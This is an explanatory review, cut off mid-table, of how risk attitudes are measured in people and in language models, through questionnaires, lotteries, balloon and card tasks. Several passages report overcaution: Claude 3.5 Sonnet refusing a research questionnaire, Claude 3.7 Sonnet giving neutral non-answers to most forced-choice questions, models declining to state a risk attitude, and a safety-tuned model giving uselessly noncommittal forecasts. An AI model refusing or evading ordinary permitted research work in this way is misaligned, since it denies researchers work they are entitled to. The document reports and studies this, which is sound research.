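# Self-reported risk attitudes and risky choices in language models

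## Risk questionnaires, gambles and what they show in people

A language model is a program that has learnt from very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. To find out how much risk a model will take, researchers can ask it, usually with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and its answers are its self-report. Researchers can also offer it options with uncertain payoffs and record its pick, which is a risky choice. Asking takes far less work. If the answers predicted the choices, a bank could screen a model in a few minutes before letting it handle trades, and could perhaps adjust how much risk it takes by telling it what character to play. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that both uses assume a single disposition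 lies behind a model's answers and its choices.

Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether to trust what people say about their own preferences. One camp trusts introspection and collects stated preferences. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) describes the other camp as believing that only choices with money at stake reveal what someone wants. Most of the instruments that researchers now give to language models come from one of these two camps.

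### Questionnaires

The shortest risk questionnaire has one question, which is whether the respondent generally takes risks or tries to avoid them. A single number can't show that a person can be reckless on a mountain but timid with savings.

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, measures risk-taking separately in ethical, financial, health, recreational and social life. Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published it in 2002, and Blais and Weber shortened it to 30 activities in 2006. Respondents rate how likely they are to do each activity, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The activities include white-water rafting at high water in the spring (recreational), betting a day's income on the horses (financial), passing off somebody else's work as one's own (ethical) and disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue (social). The scale's use of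 "risk" is broad enough to cover the social items, which don't involve losing money and on which many people would consider a high score a virtue.

DOSPERT also has a risk-perception form, on which respondents rate how risky the same activities are. Researchers who collect only the risk-taking form cannot tell whether an answer reflects how someone feels about danger or how much danger they think there is. Someone who would never go rafting may dislike danger, or may simply believe that rafting kills a lot of people. A river guide who would go tomorrow may have no taste for danger and just see little of it on the river.

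Sensation seeking is a related trait that combines a desire for novel and intense experiences with a willingness to take risks to get them. Marvin Zuckerman's Sensation Seeking Scale divides it into thrill and adventure seeking, experience seeking, disinhibition and boredom susceptibility. In the best-known edition, respondents choose one statement from each of 40 pairs. In one pair, the choice is between wishing to be a mountain climber and being baffled by people who climb. A brief version has eight statements, each rated from 1 to 5, for a total between 8 and 40. In *Event-related potentials in response to feedback following risk-taking*, volunteers completed the brief scale as well as a balloon task and a card task, and their totals ranged from 11 to 37. Because the trait involves risk only as something people accept for excitement, being easily bored by others probably doesn't predict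 much about how much someone would pay for a lottery ticket.

### Lotteries and the price of a gamble

A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, such as a ticket that pays $100 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the average payoff over many plays, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. The ticket's expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, but many people would sell it for less than $50. A chooser's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure amount they value exactly as much as the lottery. A certainty equivalent below the expected value means the chooser is risk averse, and one above it means the chooser is risk seeking.

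To compare choosers across tickets of different sizes, economists usually turn the certainty equivalent into a single number by way of a utility formula. The common choice is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(x) = x^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

Here u(x) is the value that the chooser puts on x dollars, and θ sets how fast an extra dollar loses its worth as x grows. (At θ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and the logarithm of x takes its place.) The certainty equivalent c is the amount whose utility equals the average utility of the ticket:

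c^(1−θ) / (1−θ) = 0.5 × 100^(1−θ) / (1−θ), which gives c = 100 × 0.5^(1/(1−θ))

With θ = 0, the exponent is 1 and c is $50, so the chooser is risk-neutral, caring only about expected value. With θ = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and c is $25. A negative θ describes a risk seeker; at θ = −1, c is about $71. "Constant relative" means that c stays the same fraction of the prize when the prize changes. If the prize rises to $1,000, the chooser with θ = 0.5 will want $250 instead of $25.

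Experimenters rarely ask for c directly. They often use a price list, in which each row offers a choice between the same lottery and a sure amount that increases from row to row. Someone who chooses the lottery over $20 but chooses $30 over the lottery has a certainty equivalent between those two amounts, which the formula converts to a θ between about 0.42 and 0.57.

People are risk-averse on average for gains. *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* reports a mean exponent for gains of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.22. This mean corresponds to θ = 0.32, and someone with that θ would value the $100 ticket at roughly $36. The same study found that people were close to risk-neutral on average for losses, so a person's measured risk aversion can differ between gains and losses even within one kind of task.

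### Balloons and cards

Psychologists wanted a task that resembled the way people get into trouble by going on a bit longer more closely than lotteries do. *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (Lejuez, Richards and colleagues, 2002) introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, or BART, in which the player pumps up a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds 5 cents to a temporary account. The player can stop at any moment and bank the money, but loses that balloon's money if it bursts first. The original version, reproduced in the PsyToolkit library of psychology experiments, has 90 balloons in three colours, with average burst points of 4, 16 and 64 pumps. Later researchers mostly use the 64-pump kind, whose burst point is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 128.

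For that balloon the best stopping point is easy to derive. A player who plans k pumps gets the money only if the burst point lies above k, and the probability of that is (128 − k)/128. Average earnings, counted in pumps, are therefore

k × (1 − k/128)

This is a parabola that starts and ends at zero and peaks halfway, at k = 64, where the player earns an average of 32 pumps' worth, or $1.60, per balloon. Looking one pump ahead gives the same answer. After 63 safe pumps, 65 burst points remain possible. At one of them the player loses the earnings from all 63 pumps, and at each of the other 64 the player gains one more pump's worth, so the 64th pump is just worth taking. After that, another pump loses more than it gains on average.

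Average earnings change very little near the peak, so a player who always stops at 54, or at 74, still averages 31.2. Real players stop much earlier. In the first published run they averaged about 28 pumps on these balloons, which earns just under 22. One can read that as risk aversion and quantify it. A CRRA chooser who knew the burst rule would stop at k = 128 × (1 − θ)/(2 − θ), which is about 43 pumps for θ = 0.5 and 28 pumps for θ = 0.72. At the typical lottery value of θ = 0.32, the player would stop at about 52.

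That comparison is unfair because BART players do not know the burst rule and learn from the balloons that burst as they play. Stopping at 28 therefore reflects both dislike of risk and ignorance of the odds. Up to the 64th pump, taking more risk is also better play, so *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game* describes success in the task as confounded with risk-taking. When a balloon bursts, the player's intended number of pumps is unknown. The usual fix, averaging only over balloons that survived, disproportionately excludes trials in which the player was bold. In an automatic version of the task, the player states the number of pumps in advance, which removes this last problem.

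In the Columbia Card Task, the player sees 32 cards face down and decides how many to turn over. According to UBC Sauder's *Columbia Card Task (CCT)*, the settings vary from round to round, with one to three loss cards in the deck, 10, 20 or 30 points for each gain card, and 250, 500 or 750 points deducted for a loss card. Turning over a loss card also ends the round. The player's instructions in Columbia University's *Columbia Card Task* indicate that the player knows everything except which cards are which. In the "hot" version, the player turns over one card at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, the player only names how many cards to turn over, and the round ends.

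Take the mildest penalty, with one loss card, 10-point gains and a 250-point deduction. Suppose that the player has turned k cards safely. Then 32 − k cards remain, one of them the loss card, and turning one more changes the score on average by

[10 × (31 − k) − 250] / (32 − k) = (60 − 10k) / (32 − k)

The expected gain from the next card is just under 2 points for the first card (k = 0). It shrinks with every card and reaches zero at k = 6, so the seventh card leaves the expected score unchanged and the eighth lowers it. Over a whole round, a plan to turn k cards earns 5k(13 − k)/32 points on average, which is about 6.6 points for six cards and zero for thirteen.

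Small changes to the settings greatly change how many cards a risk-neutral player should turn over. If gain cards are worth 30 points, the player should go on to the 23rd card. If the deduction is 500 and gains stay at 10, the player should turn over none. The average number of cards turned over across many rounds therefore depends on whether the player follows the arithmetic as well as on their attitude to risk. Someone who turns over ten cards whatever the settings is cautious in one round and reckless in another, but will look moderate on average.

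### How well answers and choices agree in people

Researchers usually use correlation to measure how closely two scores are related. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other with a straight line, while a correlation of 1 means that one score determines the other exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that the two scores have in common.

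The balloon task did well by this measure at first. In 2002, Lejuez and colleagues gave it to 86 people and found that those who pumped more scored higher on sensation seeking and impulsivity. They also reported more addictive, unhealthy and unsafe behaviour, and the task accounted for some of that behaviour beyond what demographics and questionnaires could. *Risk Taking by Adolescents with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* cites work by Lejuez's group that found correlations of 0.28 to 0.44 between balloon scores and young adults' self-reported smoking, drinking, drug use and gambling. Eysenck's venturesomeness scale was an exception among the questionnaires in the 2002 study, according to a passage from the paper that PsyToolkit reproduces. This is odd, because venturesomeness in Eysenck's sense is more or less a readiness to take risks knowingly.

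With 86 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to pass the usual 5% significance test. If the true correlation is lower, only samples that overestimate it will pass. That seems to be roughly what happened, since *Individual Differences in Risky Decision Making* (2014) pooled 22 balloon studies with 2,120 participants and found correlations of 0.14 for sensation seeking and 0.10 for impulsivity. There is a link, but a correlation of 0.14 means that sensation seeking and the task share about 2% of their variation.

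Frey and colleagues ran the most thorough single test. They brought 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 into laboratories in Basel and Berlin for a day each. Each person completed 39 measures, including DOSPERT, Zuckerman's scale, the balloon task, the card task, several kinds of lottery, and counts of real risky habits such as smoking. Participants were paid according to their results in seven of the eight behavioural tasks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled existing surveys that had followed people over time, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents.

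| Average figure | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report with self-report | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Task with task | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-report with task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Stability of self-reports | 0.68 (retest after six months) | 0.61 (estimated reliability) |
| Stability of tasks | 0.46 (retest after six months) | 0.25 (estimated reliability) |

The tasks barely agree with one another, as the second row of the table shows, so their disagreement with the questionnaires doesn't show that people misdescribe themselves. When Frey and colleagues ranked their participants from boldest to most cautious on each task and averaged the ranks, the averages were almost what random ranking would have produced. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) likewise starts from evidence that a person's measured preference for risk changes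 considerably with the method.

If anything, the questionnaires track real risky behavior better than the tasks do. They correlated at 0.13 with counts of real risky activities, against 0.03 for the tasks, though both the questionnaires and the counts rely on people's own reports, which somewhat inflates the first figure. A statistical factor for general risk preference appeared across the questionnaires and the reported habits, with a retest correlation of 0.85, but it explained almost none of the variation in the tasks. It also correlated weakly with the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, positively with openness and extraversion and negatively with conscientiousness and agreeableness.

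Tasks measure risk preference poorly. Frey and colleagues suspect that people answer questionnaires by recalling episodes from their own lives, and can draw on the same episodes for any questionnaire. In a task, they have to work out a preference on the spot, and the layout and instructions influence them. The sums at stake may also be too small for people to care, though answers to unpaid questionnaires are consistent with no money at stake. Task choices also partly reflect cognitive ability. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found small positive correlations between cognitive ability and self-reported risk tolerance. In tasks, the correlation was zero on average but varied a great deal between methods. A person with high cognitive ability can therefore appear risk-seeking in one task and risk-averse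 in another for reasons that have little to do with their attitude to risk.

Noise also explains part of the gap. Two measures cannot be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With the reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 in the table, that ceiling is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, even if a questionnaire and a gamble measure exactly the same trait. The observed correlation is 0.1 or lower, so most of the gap remains after allowing for noise. Bagaïni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different approach, finding that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

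A language model's questionnaire answers should therefore not be expected to match its choices perfectly. If a model's DOSPERT score did not predict its card-turning, the model would be much like the healthy adults studied in Basel. The mismatch would still matter to a bank that uses a questionnaire to screen a trading model, because the bank needs the answers to predict the trades, even if a human trader's answers would not. The human figures are mainly a reason not to conclude from a mismatch that the model is hiding something or has no dispositions. The instruments disagree in people as well, and some of that disagreement comes from the instruments themselves.

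The human results show only whether people who call themselves bold take more risks than other people do. Testing the same thing in models requires many models, or one model playing many characters, and neither is obviously a fair substitute for 1,507 separate adults. With a dozen models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so one the size of the human correlation would not pass. But a researcher can change a single model in ways that are impossible with a volunteer, by rewriting its character, retraining it or altering its internal workings, and then see whether its answers and choices change together.

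### When the respondent is a language model

The first difference is that a model has no personal history of taking risks. If questionnaires work in people because people consult their own past, a model has to rate its chance of going rafting without that source. Its rating has to come from what people have written about rafting and about themselves, from whatever later training did to the way the model speaks, and from the prompt, which is the text the researcher gives it. The choices differ too. Economists trusted choices over words because choices had real consequences, but a model that "bets" $100 in a text prompt loses nothing, so its bet is only another verbal response.

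Prompts therefore strongly affect the results, and questionnaires and tasks need different ones, which creates a problem that Kocielnik and colleagues describe. If the questionnaire and the task share one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and may act to match them, so agreement could be due to priming. If they run in separate conversations, the two prompts may put the model in such different states that disagreement also proves little. Games with feedback add another difficulty, because a model in a new conversation remembers nothing. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) handled this in *CogBench*, a set of psychology experiments that they ran on 35 models, by writing the balloon task out as text and adding the model's past moves to each new prompt.

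A model's answers also depend on how they are sampled. At each step a model produces a probability for every possible next piece of text, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely text, and at zero the model always gives its most likely answer. Suppose a model puts 60% on "5" and 40% on "3" for some DOSPERT item. At temperature zero it will answer 5 every time, as if it had put 100% on "5", although its average answer is 4.2. Coda-Forno and colleagues used temperature zero. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities directly, which avoids random variation from sampling but requires access that companies do not always give to outsiders.

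Repeated runs can mislead in a related way. A thousand runs of one model measure that model's spread of answers very precisely, but they still count as only one respondent. In people, a retest correlation of 0.68 after six months is evidence of a lasting trait. Getting the same answer twice from a model is not comparable evidence, because a model at temperature zero should repeat itself almost exactly on the same prompt. Rewording the item or reversing the order of the answer options is a more informative retest.

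A model may also have seen the test in training. The DOSPERT items have been in print since 2002, along with scoring keys and many papers that report the average student's answers, so a model may be reproducing a typical respondent's answers instead of describing itself. The tasks have been published too, including the fact that 64 is the right number of pumps, but a researcher can easily change them. If the burst points run from 1 to 90, the best stopping point is 45, and a model that still pumps 64 times is repeating the published answer. Coda-Forno and colleagues see it as an advantage of such experiments that a program can generate many new ones. Questionnaires are harder to vary, because if the wording changes much, the human scores used to interpret the results no longer apply.

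## What models say about their own risk-taking

### DOSPERT scores of twelve models

DOSPERT includes items about smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, sharing a flat with a stranger and lending out a month's salary. A language model can't do any of these things, so one that answered literally would choose "extremely unlikely" every time. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave the scale to 12 models without assigning them a character, and none answered literally. It isn't obvious whose risk attitudes their scores describe.

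The researchers used a version with 50 items, ten for each of the five domains, and five answers from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). They added up the answers and converted each sum to a percentage of the maximum. A model that always answers 1 scores 20, and a score of 60 means an average answer of 3, which is "not sure" in this version. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the stronger commercial models of 2024, to the very small LLaMA 3.2-3b. Developers have since replaced all of them.

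| Domain | Lowest score | Average of 12 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational | 52 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 69.5 | 82 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Social | 52 (Gemma 2-9b) | 66.0 | 74 (moonshot-v1) |
| Financial | 36 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 55.0 | 80 (LLaMA 3.2-3b) |
| Health and safety | 20 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 33.0 | 52 (LLaMA 3.2-3b) |
| Ethical | 20 (five models) | 22.3 | 28 (Vicuna-7b-v1.5) |

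Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest total score, 38.4, and LLaMA 3.2-3b the highest, 61.2. The models differed most on the financial items, where Claude's average answer was 1.8 and LLaMA's was 4, or "likely". Qwen2.5-7b also scored high on these items (78), which Zeng and colleagues tentatively attribute to financial training data, though they did not test this. Five models gave the lowest possible answer to all ten ethical items, and the highest average was 1.4, so these items barely affect the ranking. The models were more willing to take recreational and social risks, with average answers slightly above "not sure".

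Zeng and colleagues ran the test five times on each of six models. The standard deviation of a model's total score ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2.23 for LLaMA 3.2-3b, and the differences between models were mostly larger than that. Only ERNIE 3.5 (45.2 to 48.8) and moonshot-v1 (46.8 to 50.4) had overlapping ranges. The researchers conclude that models have fairly stable and distinct risk profiles. However, they used the same prompt throughout, so rewording it might still change the scores a lot.

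They also didn't give the models any gambles, so their data can't show whether the answers predict any behaviour. Other researchers have compared models' Big Five scores with their card choices, or given DOSPERT to a model after training it on lotteries.

### Minor misdeeds and borrowed characters

After five models scored at the bottom of DOSPERT's ethical range, Zeng and colleagues wrote a longer scale with help from language models. The Ethical Decision-Making Risk Attitude Scale (EDRAS) has 106 statements: 41 about dishonesty for personal gain, 30 about breaking traffic, school or work rules, 21 about offending others, nine about behaviour in public places and five about infidelity. Many of the misdeeds are small, such as stepping on the seats of a bus or train. Answers run from 1 to 7, so the lowest possible score is 14.3% of the maximum.

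The models' scores did differ on the milder items. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2, close to the minimum, while Vicuna-7b-v1.5 scored 43.1, which is an average answer of about 3. ERNIE 3.5 had given the lowest answer to every ethical item in DOSPERT but scored 31.8 on EDRAS. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to complete the scale.

A model's caution about ethics was a poor predictor of its caution in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the third-highest DOSPERT total but the second-lowest EDRAS score, while GLM-4-9b was relatively cautious on DOSPERT but had the second-highest EDRAS score. Across the eight models with both scores, the rank correlation is only about 0.25, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models. This is a reason to be wary of calling a model "risk-averse" because it rejects unethical risks such as shoplifting.

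Zeng and colleagues also told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer DOSPERT as a farmer, a freelance artist or a member of one of several ethnic groups. Its answers as an artist were bolder than its default on health and money, and its answers as a farmer were more cautious on social, recreational and financial risks. The researchers also report figures of 58.8 for men and 41.2 for women. These add up to 100, so they may be shares of a combined total, but both are also possible DOSPERT scores. If they are scores, telling Claude to answer as a man raised its total by about 20 points, nearly the whole gap between the most cautious and the boldest of the 12 models.

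EDRAS scores shifted just as easily with the assigned role. Moonshot-v1 scored 16.3 as a teacher and 37.9 as a politician, and 26.4 as a graduate of a top-ten university and 48.4 as a graduate of a junior college. Zeng and colleagues wanted to expose stereotypes, and these scores do look stereotyped. They also affect how to read the scores of models given no role, because a model that can answer as a teacher or a politician presumably still answers as some character when nobody names one. I think it would be wrong to call that character "the model itself" without further evidence. The most likely candidate is the helpful assistant that the developer trained the model to play.

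### Declining a risk and seeing one

Zeng and colleagues used only the risk-taking form of DOSPERT. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used the risk-perception form in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They gave both forms, as part of a large set of tests, to 20 models, the newest from 2024. They took their human figures from earlier studies. Their sample prompts begin by telling the model to act like a survey participant, which makes it even less clear whether the answers describe the model or a typical participant.

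On ethics and on health and safety, the models showed far more concern than people do. In other domains, the models' willingness to take risks did not match their ratings of the danger the way it does in people, but the sentence in which Zhou and colleagues report this is ambiguous. It could mean that the models were very reluctant to take risks of any kind, including extreme sports, but often rated those activities as less dangerous than people do. It could also mean the reverse, that the models saw danger everywhere but were more willing than people to accept it. The high recreational scores that Zeng and colleagues found fit the second reading somewhat better.

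Weber and Blais designed DOSPERT to allow for this. In their framework, how likely someone is to do something depends on what they expect to gain from it as well as on how dangerous they think it is:

likelihood of taking the risk = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

Here a is the weight on benefits, b is the weight on danger (usually negative) and c is a constant. An optional third form of the scale collects the expected benefits. Suppose that a model declines a bungee jump but rates it as no more dangerous than people do. It may put an unusually heavy weight on danger, which is what most people mean by risk aversion. It may expect no enjoyment from the jump, which would be reasonable for a program without a body. Or its c may be very low, so that it answers no to this kind of question whatever the activity. The risk-perception form rules out higher perceived danger as the reason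 for declining, but it cannot distinguish between these three explanations.

A further problem is how Zhou and colleagues score rationality. On the questionnaire, they count low risk-taking and high risk perception as more rational, so a respondent who would never disagree with an authority figure scores as more rational than one who sometimes would. In their loss-aversion task, however, they count the less loss-averse answer as more rational. For example, one question offers an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, which is worth 0.5 × $80 − 0.5 × $50 = $15 on average, and accepting the gamble scores higher than declining it. A model that declined risks in both its questionnaire answers and its choices would therefore gain points on the questionnaire and lose them on the gamble.

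### Stated labels and invested dollars

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, collected self-reports and choices from 50 models, without giving them a character to play. They used five measures and repeated each 100 times per model. Two of the five are true self-reports on risk. In one, the researchers defined "risk-loving", "risk-neutral" and "risk-averse" and asked the model which term described it best, shuffling the order of the terms each time. In the other, they asked how willing it was to take risks in general, from 0 to 10, a question economists also use in surveys of people.

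The remaining three measures are choices. In a task that economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters devised, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155), so a risk-neutral chooser should bet all $10. Someone with the typical human θ of 0.32 and no other money would bet about $2.07. The wording can be misread, though. If a model takes the winnings to include the original stake, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet nothing.

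Another task offers six options, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest pays 28 for certain, and the riskiest pays either 2 or 70. The average payoff rises from 28 to 36 over the first five options and stays at 36 for the sixth, so only a risk seeker has a reason to prefer the sixth to the fifth. In the last task, an investment scenario, the model divides money between risky and safe assets.

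Ouyang and colleagues report that each model's decisions were consistent across tasks and amounts of money, although models from the same family could differ a great deal. An earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), quantifies the link between how 30 models labelled their own risk attitudes and how they bet. The researchers asked each model 180 times for its label and 100 times how much of $10 it would bet on an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. The models tended to call themselves risk-averse. Their average bets ranged from $0.71 for Llama-2-70b-chat to the full $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b.

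Models that called themselves risk-loving bet $1.55 more than the others. The gap was $16.09 with $100 to invest and $58.55 with $500, so it stayed between about 12% and 16% of the money available. Each refusal to choose a label was associated with a bet about 1.2 cents smaller, which adds up to $2.18 for a model that refused all 180 times. Labels and bets therefore agreed in direction, but the regression does not show how often they matched, which a bank would want to know before relying on the label.

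The regression can also show that labels predict choices even when a model's choice contradicts its label. The even bet has an expected gain of zero, so anyone even slightly risk-averse under the CRRA formula should bet nothing. A model that calls itself risk-averse and bets $3 has therefore contradicted its label. But if the models that call themselves risk-loving bet $5, the $3 bet still counts in the regression as evidence that labels predict choices. The later version avoids this problem by making the bet favourable.

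The statistical certainty also looks overstated. The $1.55 gap has a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 9.32. If each of the 30 models contributed one data point, a t-statistic that large would mean that the label explained about 76% of the variation in bets, but Ouyang and colleagues call the explained share moderate. They presumably counted repeated answers from the same model as separate observations.

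The self-report in the 2024 version also involved some role-play. The researchers asked for the model's attitude to risk "as an investor but not a language model Assistant", because models otherwise tended to refuse. A model given this role may label itself by what it associates with investors. The 2025 version dropped the phrase, which makes its label question a cleaner self-report.

### General principles and particular bets

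Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, also compare models' statements with their choices, but it is doubtful that the models' statements about risk are self-reports. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet general questions about principles, then presented specific scenarios in which each option fitted one principle. For risk, they wrote 39 scenarios and six general questions, each in 11 wordings. They print none of the general risk questions, and their examples from other areas are about what people do or should do, such as whether employees' pay should depend on their contribution. A model could agree that investors should be risk-neutral without claiming to be risk-neutral itself.

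Gu and colleagues measure the gap between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in specific scenarios. In their worked example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), a deviation of 0.32. For risk, the average deviation was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Gemini's 0.260 reflects the gap between how often it endorses a principle and how often it follows it, not a 74% agreement rate. A deviation of 0.26 could come from a model that endorses a principle 100% of the time and follows it 74% of the time, or from one that endorses it 60% of the time but usually acts against it, following it only 34% of the time. The deviations behind GPT-4.1's average also differ widely between questions. On one of the six, the deviation was only 0.169, while on another it was 1.0, which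 means the model either always endorsed a principle and never followed it, or the reverse.

Some of these deviations may not be inconsistencies. Gu and colleagues changed details between scenarios to see what would alter the choice. In one pair of scenarios, the model chooses between a certain $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and in one of the two it is also told that most players recently took the gamble. Both options are worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral model can choose either, and following the other players is consistent with risk neutrality.

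The researchers excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, even though they had asked it to choose between two answers. It did choose in specific scenarios, however. A bank would learn very little about such a model from a questionnaire, even if the model's choices followed a clear pattern.

None of the researchers above, including Gu and colleagues, gave a model a sensation-seeking scale. DOSPERT's recreational items come closest, but they don't measure whether a model describes itself as easily bored, which is one of the four parts of Zuckerman's scale.

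### Why the answers are cautious

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, could explain much of the pattern in the DOSPERT scores. The models scored lowest on ethical items, where taking the risk is shameful, and above the midpoint on social items, where boldness is often admirable. But "extremely unlikely" is also the correct answer for a program asked how likely it is to forge a signature, so social desirability and accurate answers would both produce a low ethical score.

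Other self-reports fit the explanation less well. Zhou and colleagues found that all the models they tested on decision styles rated themselves as more rational than people rate themselves, but most also described themselves, less flatteringly, as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous decision-makers. This looks more like a tendency to agree with whatever statements the questionnaire contains. That tendency cannot explain low DOSPERT scores, because every DOSPERT item describes a risky act and agreeing with it raises the score. It might explain some of the high recreational scores.

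A direct test of social desirability would keep the act the same and change how bad it sounds. EDRAS comes close to this because Zeng and colleagues included pairs of similar statements to check for consistency, such as "Taking home office supplies for personal use" and "Stealing office supplies for personal use at home". A model that gave stealing the supplies a much lower likelihood than taking them would be responding to the word more than to the act.

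Safety training is further training that teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. The evidence for its effect is stronger because Ouyang and colleagues changed the training and measured what happened. For the 2024 version, they took a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters that had received little such training. They trained separate copies for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, each on about 60 question-and-answer pairs, and another copy on all 180 pairs. In one pair, the desired answer is a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

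Before this training, the model mostly called itself risk-neutral. The copy trained on all three sets called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. It also bet less and moved money from a stock-market fund into government bonds, and telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change. In the 2025 version, Ouyang and colleagues extended the experiment to five models, including GPT-4o. They estimated that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Social desirability alone would not obviously predict this, since betting a few dollars on a favourable gamble is not shameful.

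So self-reports and choices can change together when training changes, but it is less clear that a change in attitude to risk is the cause. Ouyang and colleagues also had the Mistral models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company would invest more. The average investment score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after training on harmlessness, and to 0.001 after training on all three sets, when the forecasts were no longer useful. A forecast of what a company will spend does not depend on the forecaster's own taste for risk. Training on fewer than 200 examples may have taught the model to give safe, noncommittal answers to almost anything, including calling itself risk-averse and placing small bets.

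## What models choose in lotteries and balloon tasks

Researchers have found that a model's risk-taking often varies with how it is measured, whereas comparing its self-report with its behaviour assumes that the behaviour is consistent. The same model can look cautious when it picks between two gambles and bold when it prices them, and it may choose differently when the odds are given as a list of past results instead of percentages.

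### Odds in percentages and odds in past results

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered 20 models three pairs of lotteries. The pairs resemble famous examples from behavioural economics, but the researchers changed the numbers to make it harder for a model to repeat a published answer.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A and B | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|
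| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | A |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains, which reverses the risk-neutral choice. For gains, a CRRA chooser with the typical human θ of 0.32 would choose differently from a risk-neutral one only in the first pair, where the averages are 0.36 apart. These lotteries are therefore better for testing whether a model follows expected value than for measuring how risk-averse it is.

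Some questions gave the odds as percentages, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, which the researchers had drawn at random using the same odds. Ge and colleagues call the difference between a chooser's answers in the two formats the description-history gap. The idea comes from research on people, who choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. They asked each model the resulting 324 questions ten times each, and gave the same lottery pairs to 360 people in the United States.

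Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, mostly followed expected value. The commercial models in this group were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) followed it much less closely. Ge and colleagues correlated how often each model picked a given option, across all versions of the questions, with how often a perfect expected-value maximiser would pick it. The correlations were 0.86 to 1 for the commercial reasoning models and less than 0.5 for the conversational models. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

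Training in mathematical reasoning seems to be the main cause of the split. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B belongs with the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics belongs with the reasoning models.

The conversational models often changed their choice when the two options swapped places, so some of their behavior had nothing to do with risk. They also reacted more strongly than the 360 people did to whether a lottery involved gains or losses. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that models show far larger gain-loss framing effects in military scenarios than in otherwise similar civilian ones.

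Ge and colleagues do not reduce the description-history gap to one number, but a formula that they fitted to the choices gives an idea of its size:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the values the chooser puts on the two options, and β measures how reliably it picks the one it values more. When β is zero, it picks each option with equal probability. When β is 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, it almost always picks the option it values more. The researchers estimated β separately for gains and losses.

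| Chooser | Gains, stated odds | Gains, history | Losses, stated odds | Losses, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 460 | 802 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 1,000 | 711 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 147 | 857 | 100 |
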